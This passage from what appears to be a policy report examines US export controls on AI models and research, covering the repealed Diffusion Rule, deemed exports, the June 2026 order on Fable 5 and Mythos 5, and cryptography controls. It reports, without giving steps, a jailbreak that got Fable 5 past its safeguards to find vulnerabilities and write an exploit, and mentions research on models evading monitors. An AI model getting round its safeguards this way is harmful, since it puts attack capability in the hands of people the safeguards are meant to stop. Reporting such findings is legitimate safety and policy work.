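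Published weights were exempt at any size. BIS knew of no open-weight model that had reached the threshold, so the exemption had little effect at the time. BIS also thought that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", and its first example of a beneficiary was small, independent groups that study the safety and trustworthiness of models. The guidelines for data centres included the same exemption. In AGORA's copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the clause is headed "Exemption for Intentional Publication" and covers weights, data and code. The word "intentional" presumably meant that stolen weights would not become exempt if the thief posted them.

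Safety research was therefore one of the reasons for the exemption, but the exemption was not limited to it. A group that wanted to look for deception in an open model could download the weights, and so could a group that wanted to build a stronger model from them. The exemption did not help a safety group abroad that needed the weights of a leading closed model, however valuable its project. The rule did, however, waive the licence requirement for sharing weights with foreign employees of organisations based in the United States or the 18 partner countries and places.

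The exemption also covered some unpublished models. Anyone could retrain a published model and keep the new version private, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or a higher limit tied to the best published model. This would have covered almost any alignment experiment. Developers could also export the weights of a closed model if it took less training than would be needed to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model if a better one was free. So whenever a developer published a stronger model, its competitors could have exported more of their closed ones.

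None of this took practical effect. The Trump administration announced the rescission of the Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department complained of burdensome requirements and damage to relations with dozens of countries, and told its staff not to enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and confirmed there that the government had never enforced it.

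The new rule mainly covers chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. So an American interpretability team can share unpublished findings with a university in Singapore, but an exporter needs a licence to send that university the advanced chips needed to reproduce them.

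The repeal removed the general threshold for weights, but the government can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. It could also bring back a broader control. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. If courts treated weights as speech, the government would have much less freedom to drop an exemption for published models.

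### Why publication is a poor test for a safety exemption

Because a limit on AI-assisted AI development is not meant to keep information from foreigners, a publication test would misclassify work in both directions.

Confidential safety work inside companies would fail the exclusion's publication test. A team that discovers how a model can evade its monitors has good reason to fix the problem before describing it, and perhaps never to publish the details. Failing the test restricts such a team fairly little under the EAR, since American colleagues can still share the results with each other within the United States, but a limit on the research itself would force the team to stop.

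Published capability research would qualify for the exclusion. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Their paper probably did more for AI capabilities than any other of its decade, but it would have met the EAR's conditions because they were free to publish it and did.

The test would still keep a good deal of capability research under the limits, because leading companies now keep many of their best methods secret. BIS observed in 2025 that unpublished improvements let the developers of closed models get more from the same computing power. If a company had to publish such a method to qualify, it would lose its lead, and outsiders would learn what it had done. But they could then use the method to speed up their own AI research, which would work against the law's aim of slowing that research.

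A company could also exploit the exclusion's reliance on intent. Section 734.8 sets no deadline for publication. Suppose a company let AI agents run experiments for a year while it intended to publish, trained its next model with the results and then decided to keep them secret. The EAR would control the results only from then on. That usually protects the secret well enough, because a company that may want to keep a method secret has little reason to show it to foreign competitors before deciding. Under a limit on AI-assisted AI development, the decision would come too late, because the company would already have the stronger model.

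The exclusion doesn't mention tools, and this omission would do even more harm to safety researchers. With an exemption copied from section 734.8, they could publish their findings but might not be allowed to use the coding agents and models their experiments require. A safety exemption would have to cover the tools explicitly. The Diffusion Rule's allowance for retraining published models did something like this, using a number researchers could calculate before they began. But it applied equally to anyone who retrained a model to make it more capable.

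## How did the rules on sharing technology with foreign nationals reach researchers?

Under the deemed-export rule, explaining a technology to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can legally count as exporting it to that person's country. From 2004 to 2007, officials and universities argued over which people and activities the rule should cover. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and used export law to stop foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

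### How a deemed export works

Two terms in the EAR, "foreign person" and "release", determine whether a deemed export has taken place. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, except refugees and people who have asylum. So a Chinese engineer on a work visa may need a licence, but one with a green card has the same access as an American.

A release happens when someone actually learns the technology, for example by studying a design or hearing it explained. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. A foreign student may therefore run a program even if they would need a licence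 to see its source code.

If someone has held several nationalities, the EAR count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. ITAR, the stricter rules for military items, count every citizenship the person has ever held and any current permanent residency.

Whether the laboratory needs a licence then depends on the technology and the visitor's country. Suppose it has unpublished instructions for making an advanced chip. If it would need a licence to email them to China, it also needs one to show them to a Chinese visitor, but it may not need one for a French visitor. Sharing published information or the results of fundamental research requires no licence, so many academics rarely have to think about the rule.

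### Birthplace and the word "and"

In March 2004, the Commerce Department's inspector general warned that the rule might not keep sensitive technology from foreign nationals in the United States. Under the rule, someone born in Iran who had become a Canadian citizen counted as Canadian, whatever ties to Iran remained. The inspector general recommended using country of birth instead.

The inspector general also found a gap in the rules on equipment. The EAR control technology for the "use" of certain machines, and they define use as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Because of the "and", instructions counted only if they covered all six activities. A foreign student could therefore learn to operate a controlled instrument without a licence if the instructions left out overhaul, for example. The inspector general wanted to replace "and" with "or", so that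 operating instructions alone would count.

Universities were already trying to explain the rules to their staff. The month before, COGR, the association of research universities, had published *Export Controls and Universities* (2004), a guide with case studies. The recommended changes would have made compliance much harder. When the Commerce Department asked for public comments on both recommendations in March 2005, it received more than 300, many from universities.

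The universities objected that birthplace is weak evidence of the loyalty of someone who left a country as a small child, and that judging people by it was unfair. The change to the definition of "use" would have required universities to find the controlled instruments in every laboratory, work out which nationalities needed a licence for each one, and check who used them. Much of this equipment was also sold abroad.

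The inspector general's recommendations would have affected a great many people to catch a few. The inspector general was right that a recent change of citizenship can hide old ties, but a gap in a rule does not show how much technology is leaking through it. The department withdrew the plan in May 2006. It kept the test of most recent citizenship or residency and confirmed that "use" meant all six activities together.

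It then asked a committee of outside experts, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, to rethink the rule. In December 2007, the committee concluded that the rule was no longer effective and proposed controlling fewer technologies more tightly. Outside specialists would review the list every year and remove items that no longer belonged, and organisations with good records could share technology more freely among their own staff. The committee still wanted officials to consider a person's birthplace, along with their past residence, citizenship and activities.

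A short list is easier to follow than a long one, and it doesn't affect most laboratories. But to write one, officials must know which technologies matter, and the agencies that tried to define a grey area in 1983 could not agree on which ones did. The department never rewrote the rule to follow the committee's plan.

### United States v. Roth

The Roth case began as an ordinary research contract. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, was working on a US Air Force project with a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies. They wanted to control military drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change how air flows over a wing. Two of Roth's graduate students, Xin Dai from China and Sirous Nourgostar from Iran, had access to project data.

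The original plan was to give the controlled data to an American student and let Dai do the rest, but Dai later saw reports that contained controlled data. The university's export control officer warned Roth that the rules applied. Roth still took project material on a trip to China in 2006 and, while there, had a paper with project data emailed through a Chinese professor's account.

In September 2008, a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and illegal exports under the Arms Export Control Act, the law that ITAR implements. In 2009, the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

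Roth had argued that this was early university research that had not yet produced anything for a weapon. But the Air Force contract restricted who could see the results, so ITAR's exclusion did not cover the work, even though the students were university researchers. On appeal, Roth also argued that the data did not concern a military item because the team had tested the actuators in a wind tunnel, not on a military drone. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in January 2011 because the purpose of the project was to put the actuators on a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that Roth knew the technology was on the list of controlled munitions.

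Roth had a restrictive military contract and an explicit warning, so his case involved more than careless talk about unpublished results. An alignment researcher would seldom have either. But the arrangement that failed in his case is common in universities, where students of several nationalities share an office, a computer and a weekly progress report.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

By 2025, officials were paying more attention to people who worked on AI. Export Compliance Daily's *US Warns of Rising Export Control Risks for Academia, Researchers* (2025) describes government guidance that told experts in AI and certain other fields to be especially careful, and warned them about foreign governments' recruitment programmes. The following March, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told university lawyers that the long-standing exclusion of basic and applied research from the deemed-export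 rule might narrow, particularly for projects or partners that raised security concerns.

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released the models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to export them. The order, which had nothing to do with universities, applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

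Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comments that stopped the 2005 proposal. BIS has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that those letters usually concerned particular buyers, while this one applied to every foreign national in the world.

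Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. That risk doesn't explain why Anthropic would need a licence for a Canadian, though a model that is good at finding security holes might well interest those services. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person regardless of country.

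The letter made nationality matter less than any earlier version of the rule had, because it treated all foreigners alike. For someone who was born an Iranian citizen, became a Canadian citizen and works in the United States on a visa, the rules and proposals compare as follows:

| Rule or proposal | Country that counts |
|---|---|
| EAR | Canada |
| ITAR | Canada and Iran |
| Inspector general's recommendation (2004) | Iran |
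| Advisory committee's proposal (2007) | Officials would weigh birthplace, residence, citizenship and activities |
| Letter to Anthropic (June 2026) | Irrelevant, since every foreign person required a licence |

BIS did not consult widely before sending the letter. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that when Kessler was asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models.

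### What set it off

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so the report is hard to dismiss as an attack by a rival.

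Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor. It later tested other models on the examples in the report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, and Amazon or the government could easily have repeated the tests. The results are good evidence that this technique gave attackers little they didn't already have, but they don't rule out a better technique that would have given attackers access to more of Mythos's capabilities.

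It is still unclear whether the jailbreak was the only reason. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which a better filter on Fable 5 would not have achieved. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with the company.

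Hoefer also describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Officials can ask whether the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or they can control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models share it. Anthropic's defence depends on the first approach, which is close in spirit to the 2007 committee's short list. The second is easier to administer and lets officials act before a dangerous ability has spread and can't be taken back. But if officials applied it consistently, it would cover most leading models, and in June the government controlled only Anthropic's.

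Four members of the House, two from each party, asked 12 questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their questions included whether the department had tested all models against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction removed. A researcher deciding whether to build a project around another company's model would have wanted the same answers.

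### Does using a model count as an export?

The 2005 dispute was about whether operating a machine gives someone its technology. The order raised a similar question about AI models, because Fable 5's users send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, but never receive a copy of the model.

BIS previously held that this sort of access is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that let people abroad use software over the internet as long as nobody transferred the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power.

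The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares using a model to running object code. The EAR do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Similarly, a competitor can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Distillation is the best argument for treating access as a release, since enough answers can transfer some of the model's abilities. But this argument applies to people who collect answers on a huge scale, and hardly to a visiting student who wants help with a statistics script.

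The government has a better case on the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. A control on weights would affect only the foreign Anthropic employees who handle them, not the company's customers. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an answer helping someone build a cyberweapon might itself be technology, which the EAR define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. But the letter named the models, not particular answers, and most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with weapons.

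The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software, because Fable 5 was so widely available. This argument is weaker. If users never receive the software, it is hard to say that Anthropic has published it.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the licence requirement a week later, before any court had settled these questions.

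### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes' notice, according to *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, NDTV's account of reporting by The New York Times. Mistakes could have led to criminal and civil penalties, so the company shut both models down for everybody and left older ones such as Opus 4.8 running.

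R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why it was so hard to separate foreign nationals from other users. People sign up with an email address, and a cheap privacy service can disguise their location. Blocking users in foreign countries would still have left access open to foreign nationals inside the United States, whom no location check can identify. An American could also have passed Fable 5's answers to a foreign colleague. With a few months' warning, Anthropic might have collected passports and green cards, though doing so for hundreds of millions of customers would have been expensive and intrusive.

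Business customers faced the same problem indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to look for internal tools and automated agents that passed requests to the models, and to find out whether foreign employees or contractors could use these, even indirectly. For a research group, this might mean checking the nationality of everyone who could start a job on a shared coding agent. Universities had objected in 2005 to making much the same checks on people who used microscopes.

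### Foreign staff and the missing research exemption

The published descriptions of the June 12 letter mention no exemption for research. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online system, but a researcher could not claim an exception based on a project's purpose or public value. The fundamental research exclusion did not help either, because it does not cover tools.

The restriction also applied to the people who make the models safe. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reported that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals and suggested that a general rule like this could make it illegal to develop leading models, because so many foreigners work on them. That goes too far, since a company could apply for licences or reorganise its teams. Rozenshtein's more modest argument is difficult to answer: the government wanted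 Anthropic to fix a fault, but the order could bar some of the researchers needed to fix it. Rozenshtein also expected such controls to make it very difficult, over time, for American companies to attract foreign talent.

Managers at the company changed their explanations several times, according to NDTV, and nearly a week later many employees still did not understand the reason for the order.

The licence requirement also covered foreign outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it could not legally have continued testing the model unless Anthropic first obtained a licence. The same was true of security teams in allied countries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered international partners who used the models for cyber defence.

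### The security experts' objections

On June 14, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to withdraw the order and adopt an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) summarises their letter. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that many signatories regularly used other models for this work. They added that China's best models were only months behind, so taking tools from defenders could help America's adversaries more than hurt them.

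These arguments partly conflict. If other models are nearly as good, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders also lost less than the letter implies. The experts' case is most convincing for teams that had already built their work around Fable 5, since changing models mid-project takes time even if the replacement is adequate.

The objection about people applies no matter how good the models are. Gloster, an industry critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, warned that a blunt restriction could "slow patching" and "fracture teams" that rely on non-US citizens. It might also push people into less transparent workarounds. For example, a team might let its American members run every experiment and pass the output to the others, so the records would no longer show who was using the model.

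### How the government reversed the order

The government backed down in two steps. On June 26, a letter from Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go without a licence to Anthropic's foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure.

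This exemption depended on a person's employer, so a Brazilian engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5, but a Brazilian doctoral student studying the model's behaviour at an unlisted university could not. Mayer Brown noticed that the letter also did not mention Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore work with the less restricted Mythos 5, while Fable 5 still needed a licence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, thought the letter did not resolve the larger issue of what counts as an export.

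On June 30 Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use of the models and work with the government on future releases. It also offered officials computing power for their own tests and earlier access to new models. The department kept the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

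Anthropic admitted that the classifier it had added to block Amazon's technique would also stop more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. So when safety researchers got Fable 5 back, it was somewhat less useful for the work they most often give it. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that about the old safeguards, the case for an emergency ban looks weaker, although strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness.

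The government has not given up the power it claimed. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The president's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system in which developers can show new models to the government before release, but after the events of June, companies may feel some pressure to take part.

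### Free to publish, but without the tools

In both periods, the freedom to publish protected researchers less than they might have expected, because it did not necessarily cover using the technology they studied. The 2005 proposal would have let a foreign student publish results from a controlled instrument, but the university might have needed a licence before teaching the student to operate it. In June 2026, a foreign safety researcher could lawfully write a paper about how Fable 5 behaves, but could not lawfully use the model to check the paper's claims unless Anthropic had a licence.

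The rules could affect a large share of AI researchers. People on temporary visas have for years earned more than half of US doctorates in computer science, according to the National Science Foundation's annual survey of new doctorates. The Global AI Talent Tracker, by the think tank MacroPolo, covers leading researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Among those at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

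Neither figure gives the share of foreign persons at today's AI companies. MacroPolo's data are four years old and record where people studied, and many of those researchers will since have become permanent residents or citizens. The true share must be well below the 63% who took their first degree abroad, but even a much lower share would disrupt most teams. If 30% of researchers were foreign persons and teams formed at random, 88% of six-person teams would include at least one. If 10% were, 47% of teams would. Each of those teams would have to apply for licences, divide its work as Roth's team tried to do, or use a weaker model.

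A researcher can also lose access without any order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, two months after the controls ended, and reportedly declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test it beforehand. Similar American bodies did get access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had no access either. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute saw this as the start of a trend, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The reports do not establish that the June order influenced Anthropic's decision. An exemption from a licence requirement would not have helped the British evaluators, since the company was free to choose who tested its model.

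## How were the limits on cryptography research drawn, fought over and relaxed?

From the late 1970s, US officials tried to restrict research on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, by treating papers and later software as arms exports. The Justice Department decided in 1978 that requiring private researchers to get licenses to share their ideas was unconstitutional, so officials relied mainly on voluntary review of papers. The Commerce Department lifted most controls on software in January 2000, before the Supreme Court had considered whether computer code is speech.

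Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious cryptography. In the United States the work belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised the RSA system, in which the recipient of a message publishes the product of two large prime numbers and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it, and a computer cannot easily recover them from the product.

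Banks and computer companies needed encryption methods. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or would learn from published papers that their existing ciphers were weak.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association that had published Hellman's work and was planning a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing cryptography papers could break ITAR, the export rules for military items. The letter gave only a home address, but Meyer turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had acted alone, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson report.

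The warning was hard to dismiss because ITAR covered so much. Pierce (1984) explains in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the rules applied to any unclassified information that someone could use to design or make a weapon. A federal court noted that this would include the basic principles of the diesel engine, since armies use diesel trucks. A violation could bring two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

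Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal but that a prosecution was possible. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig were due to speak, but the lawyer warned that a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor, and that Stanford might struggle to justify paying the students' legal bills (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). So Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks. Nobody was prosecuted. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff had refused to say, so even a researcher who wanted to cooperate did not know what to avoid.

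Patent law gave officials a more direct power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978 for an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disobeyed, and the order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Carl Nicolai and fellow engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

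Few inventors attracted that much attention. In January 1988, Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* reported that the Patent Office was issuing about 350 new secrecy orders a year and receiving about 50 petitions for relief. One order in 1987 covered a way to prove your identity without revealing your secret code. Shamir and two colleagues had developed the method in Israel with Israeli money, and had already presented it at conferences, including two in California. The US Army had requested the order without knowing this, and the law obliged the Patent Office to comply. American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, and the government withdrew the order within two days. Landau thought the NSA had probably helped get it withdrawn, since its cryptographers knew the work.

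### The Justice Department's opinion

President Carter's science adviser asked the Justice Department whether ITAR could lawfully restrict private research on cryptography. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in May 1978 in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. The office concluded that requiring a licence to publish cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because the rules lacked meaningful safeguards. Pierce identifies the missing safeguard as guaranteed review by a court. Without it, an official could refuse a licence without having to justify the refusal to a judge.

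The office later concluded that the government could require a licence from people who helped foreign enterprises develop sensitive technology, because a court had rejected a free-speech challenge from a company that had supplied missile technology to a French firm. But the government could not require a licence from a university lecturer merely because a foreign listener might take the information home and use it to make weapons. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) repeats this conclusion, with a possible exception for special circumstances such as "a grave and immediate threat to national security".

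The opinion was internal advice that did not bind the courts, and it didn't stop the Pentagon from using ITAR against the speakers in San Diego in 1982. The Office of Legal Counsel had advised the State Department to narrow the rules rather than wait for a court to do so. Until the department narrowed them, scientists could face an expensive trial even if they were right about the Constitution.

### Voluntary review

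Inman, who ran the NSA before moving to the CIA, first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act. An internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs calls the bill "dead on arrival". The NSA also tried to influence grants. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two proposals, one from Adleman and one from Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both, but it required Adleman to submit any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to that clause and negotiated different wording for Rivest.

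At Inman's request, the American Council on Education then convened a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, plus the NSA's general counsel. The NSA wanted compulsory review backed by criminal penalties. The group rejected that and in 1981 proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would promptly suggest any changes, deletions or delays, explaining its reasons as fully as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the agency's suggestions nor the committee's recommendations would be binding.

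Davida, the only member to dissent, objected that voluntary review could lead to compulsory review, and that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge directly applicable to real systems. He also thought poorly protected businesses were a greater danger to the country than published ciphers.

Wallerstein reports that the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982 and found security problems in two, which were settled to everyone's satisfaction. Landau puts the number reviewed in the same period at 35, also with two requests for changes. By January 1988 the NSA had reviewed over 500 papers. It would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had withheld work at the NSA's request.

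Pierce, by contrast, wrote in 1984 that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the system. That judgement came from a book published in 1982, when the system was barely running, and it doesn't fit Landau's later total. But neither Pierce's judgement nor Landau's total shows how many authors avoided the system, and an author with an alarming result might have had the most reason to avoid it. The NSA feared that such a "blockbuster" paper would get through, and it also disliked reviewing papers that a journal already had.

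The system operated under unusually good conditions. Wallerstein describes a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency that understood their work well. AI research is far larger, with more than 5,000 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference alone in 2025, and no agency understands it as well. Even in cryptography, the system lasted only about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

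The NSA could also put pressure on authors through their employers. In 1989 Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper on new encryption functions. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* reported that Xerox executives said NSA officials had preferred it not be published, while an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it. The programmer John Gilmore (1989) wrote in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* that the agency had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. Gilmore, who had a copy of the paper and no contracts to lose, put it on the internet.

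In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and, after consulting the US government, were withholding their methods. This is the kind of voluntary restraint Inman wanted, but these two companies know the danger and can tighten security around their own models.

### Software as a munition

By the early 1990s the dispute had shifted from publishing research papers to exporting software. Most encryption software was on the State Department's munitions list, so anyone who sent it abroad needed a licence. In written answers published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the NSA defended the system and said it consistently approved over 90% of the products that the State Department referred to it. That figure leaves out products that companies never submitted and doesn't show how many they weakened before submitting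 them.

Companies usually weakened a product by shortening its key. From 1992, officials gave quick approval to mass-market software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used a network of university computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 building a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. A 40-bit American product therefore gave foreign customers little protection from a determined student, and even less from the NSA.

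Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files that gave ordinary computer users much stronger protection. Someone else put it on the internet in June 1991, and it soon spread abroad. From 1993, federal prosecutors investigated whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. They closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason, so no court decided whether posting a program on the internet is an export.

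In 1995, while the investigation was still open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Two years later, PGP's supporters sent a newer version to Europe as thousands of printed pages, which volunteers scanned and turned back into a working program. Everyone involved could defend their actions by citing the export rules, which did not restrict books.

President Clinton moved civilian encryption from ITAR to the Commerce Department's EAR in November 1996. The EAR normally exempt published software, but the Commerce Department's rule, issued on December 30, removed that exemption for encryption software. The rule explicitly exempted encryption source code printed in a book, but exporting the same code on a disk required a licence for most countries. Posting it on a website also required one, unless the owner took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. For two years, companies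 could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority obtain users' keys.

The distinction had some logic, because a person can compile and run code from a disk in minutes, while code from a book must first be typed or scanned, and a single error can stop it from working. This would delay a hobbyist by a few days or weeks but would hardly hinder a foreign intelligence service, the kind of reader the NSA worried about most.

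### Karn

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested this distinction with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. In 1994 the State Department let him export the book but not a disk of source code from it. The department rejected his free-speech argument because it controlled the disk for what the disk could do, not for any "information" on it.

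Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case. The judge assumed that source code is speech but accepted that the government was regulating the code's function rather than its ideas. Courts apply a fairly lenient test to such rules, called intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The judge thought the export rule passed and would not second-guess officials about the risk to national security.

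When the rules moved to the Commerce Department, the appeals court sent the case back to be reconsidered. The government's lawyers again asked the judge to dismiss it, in a *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, but the rules changed once more before the court decided whether the Commerce Department's rules were constitutional.

### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, a short program that turns a hash function into a cipher. A hash function condenses a message into a short fingerprint. The government controlled the export of ciphers but not of ordinary hash functions, so a few lines of code could turn an uncontrolled tool into a controlled one. Bernstein wanted to publish the program with a paper explaining it. The State Department decided that both needed a licence, despite NSDD-189's policy of leaving fundamental research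 unrestricted. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

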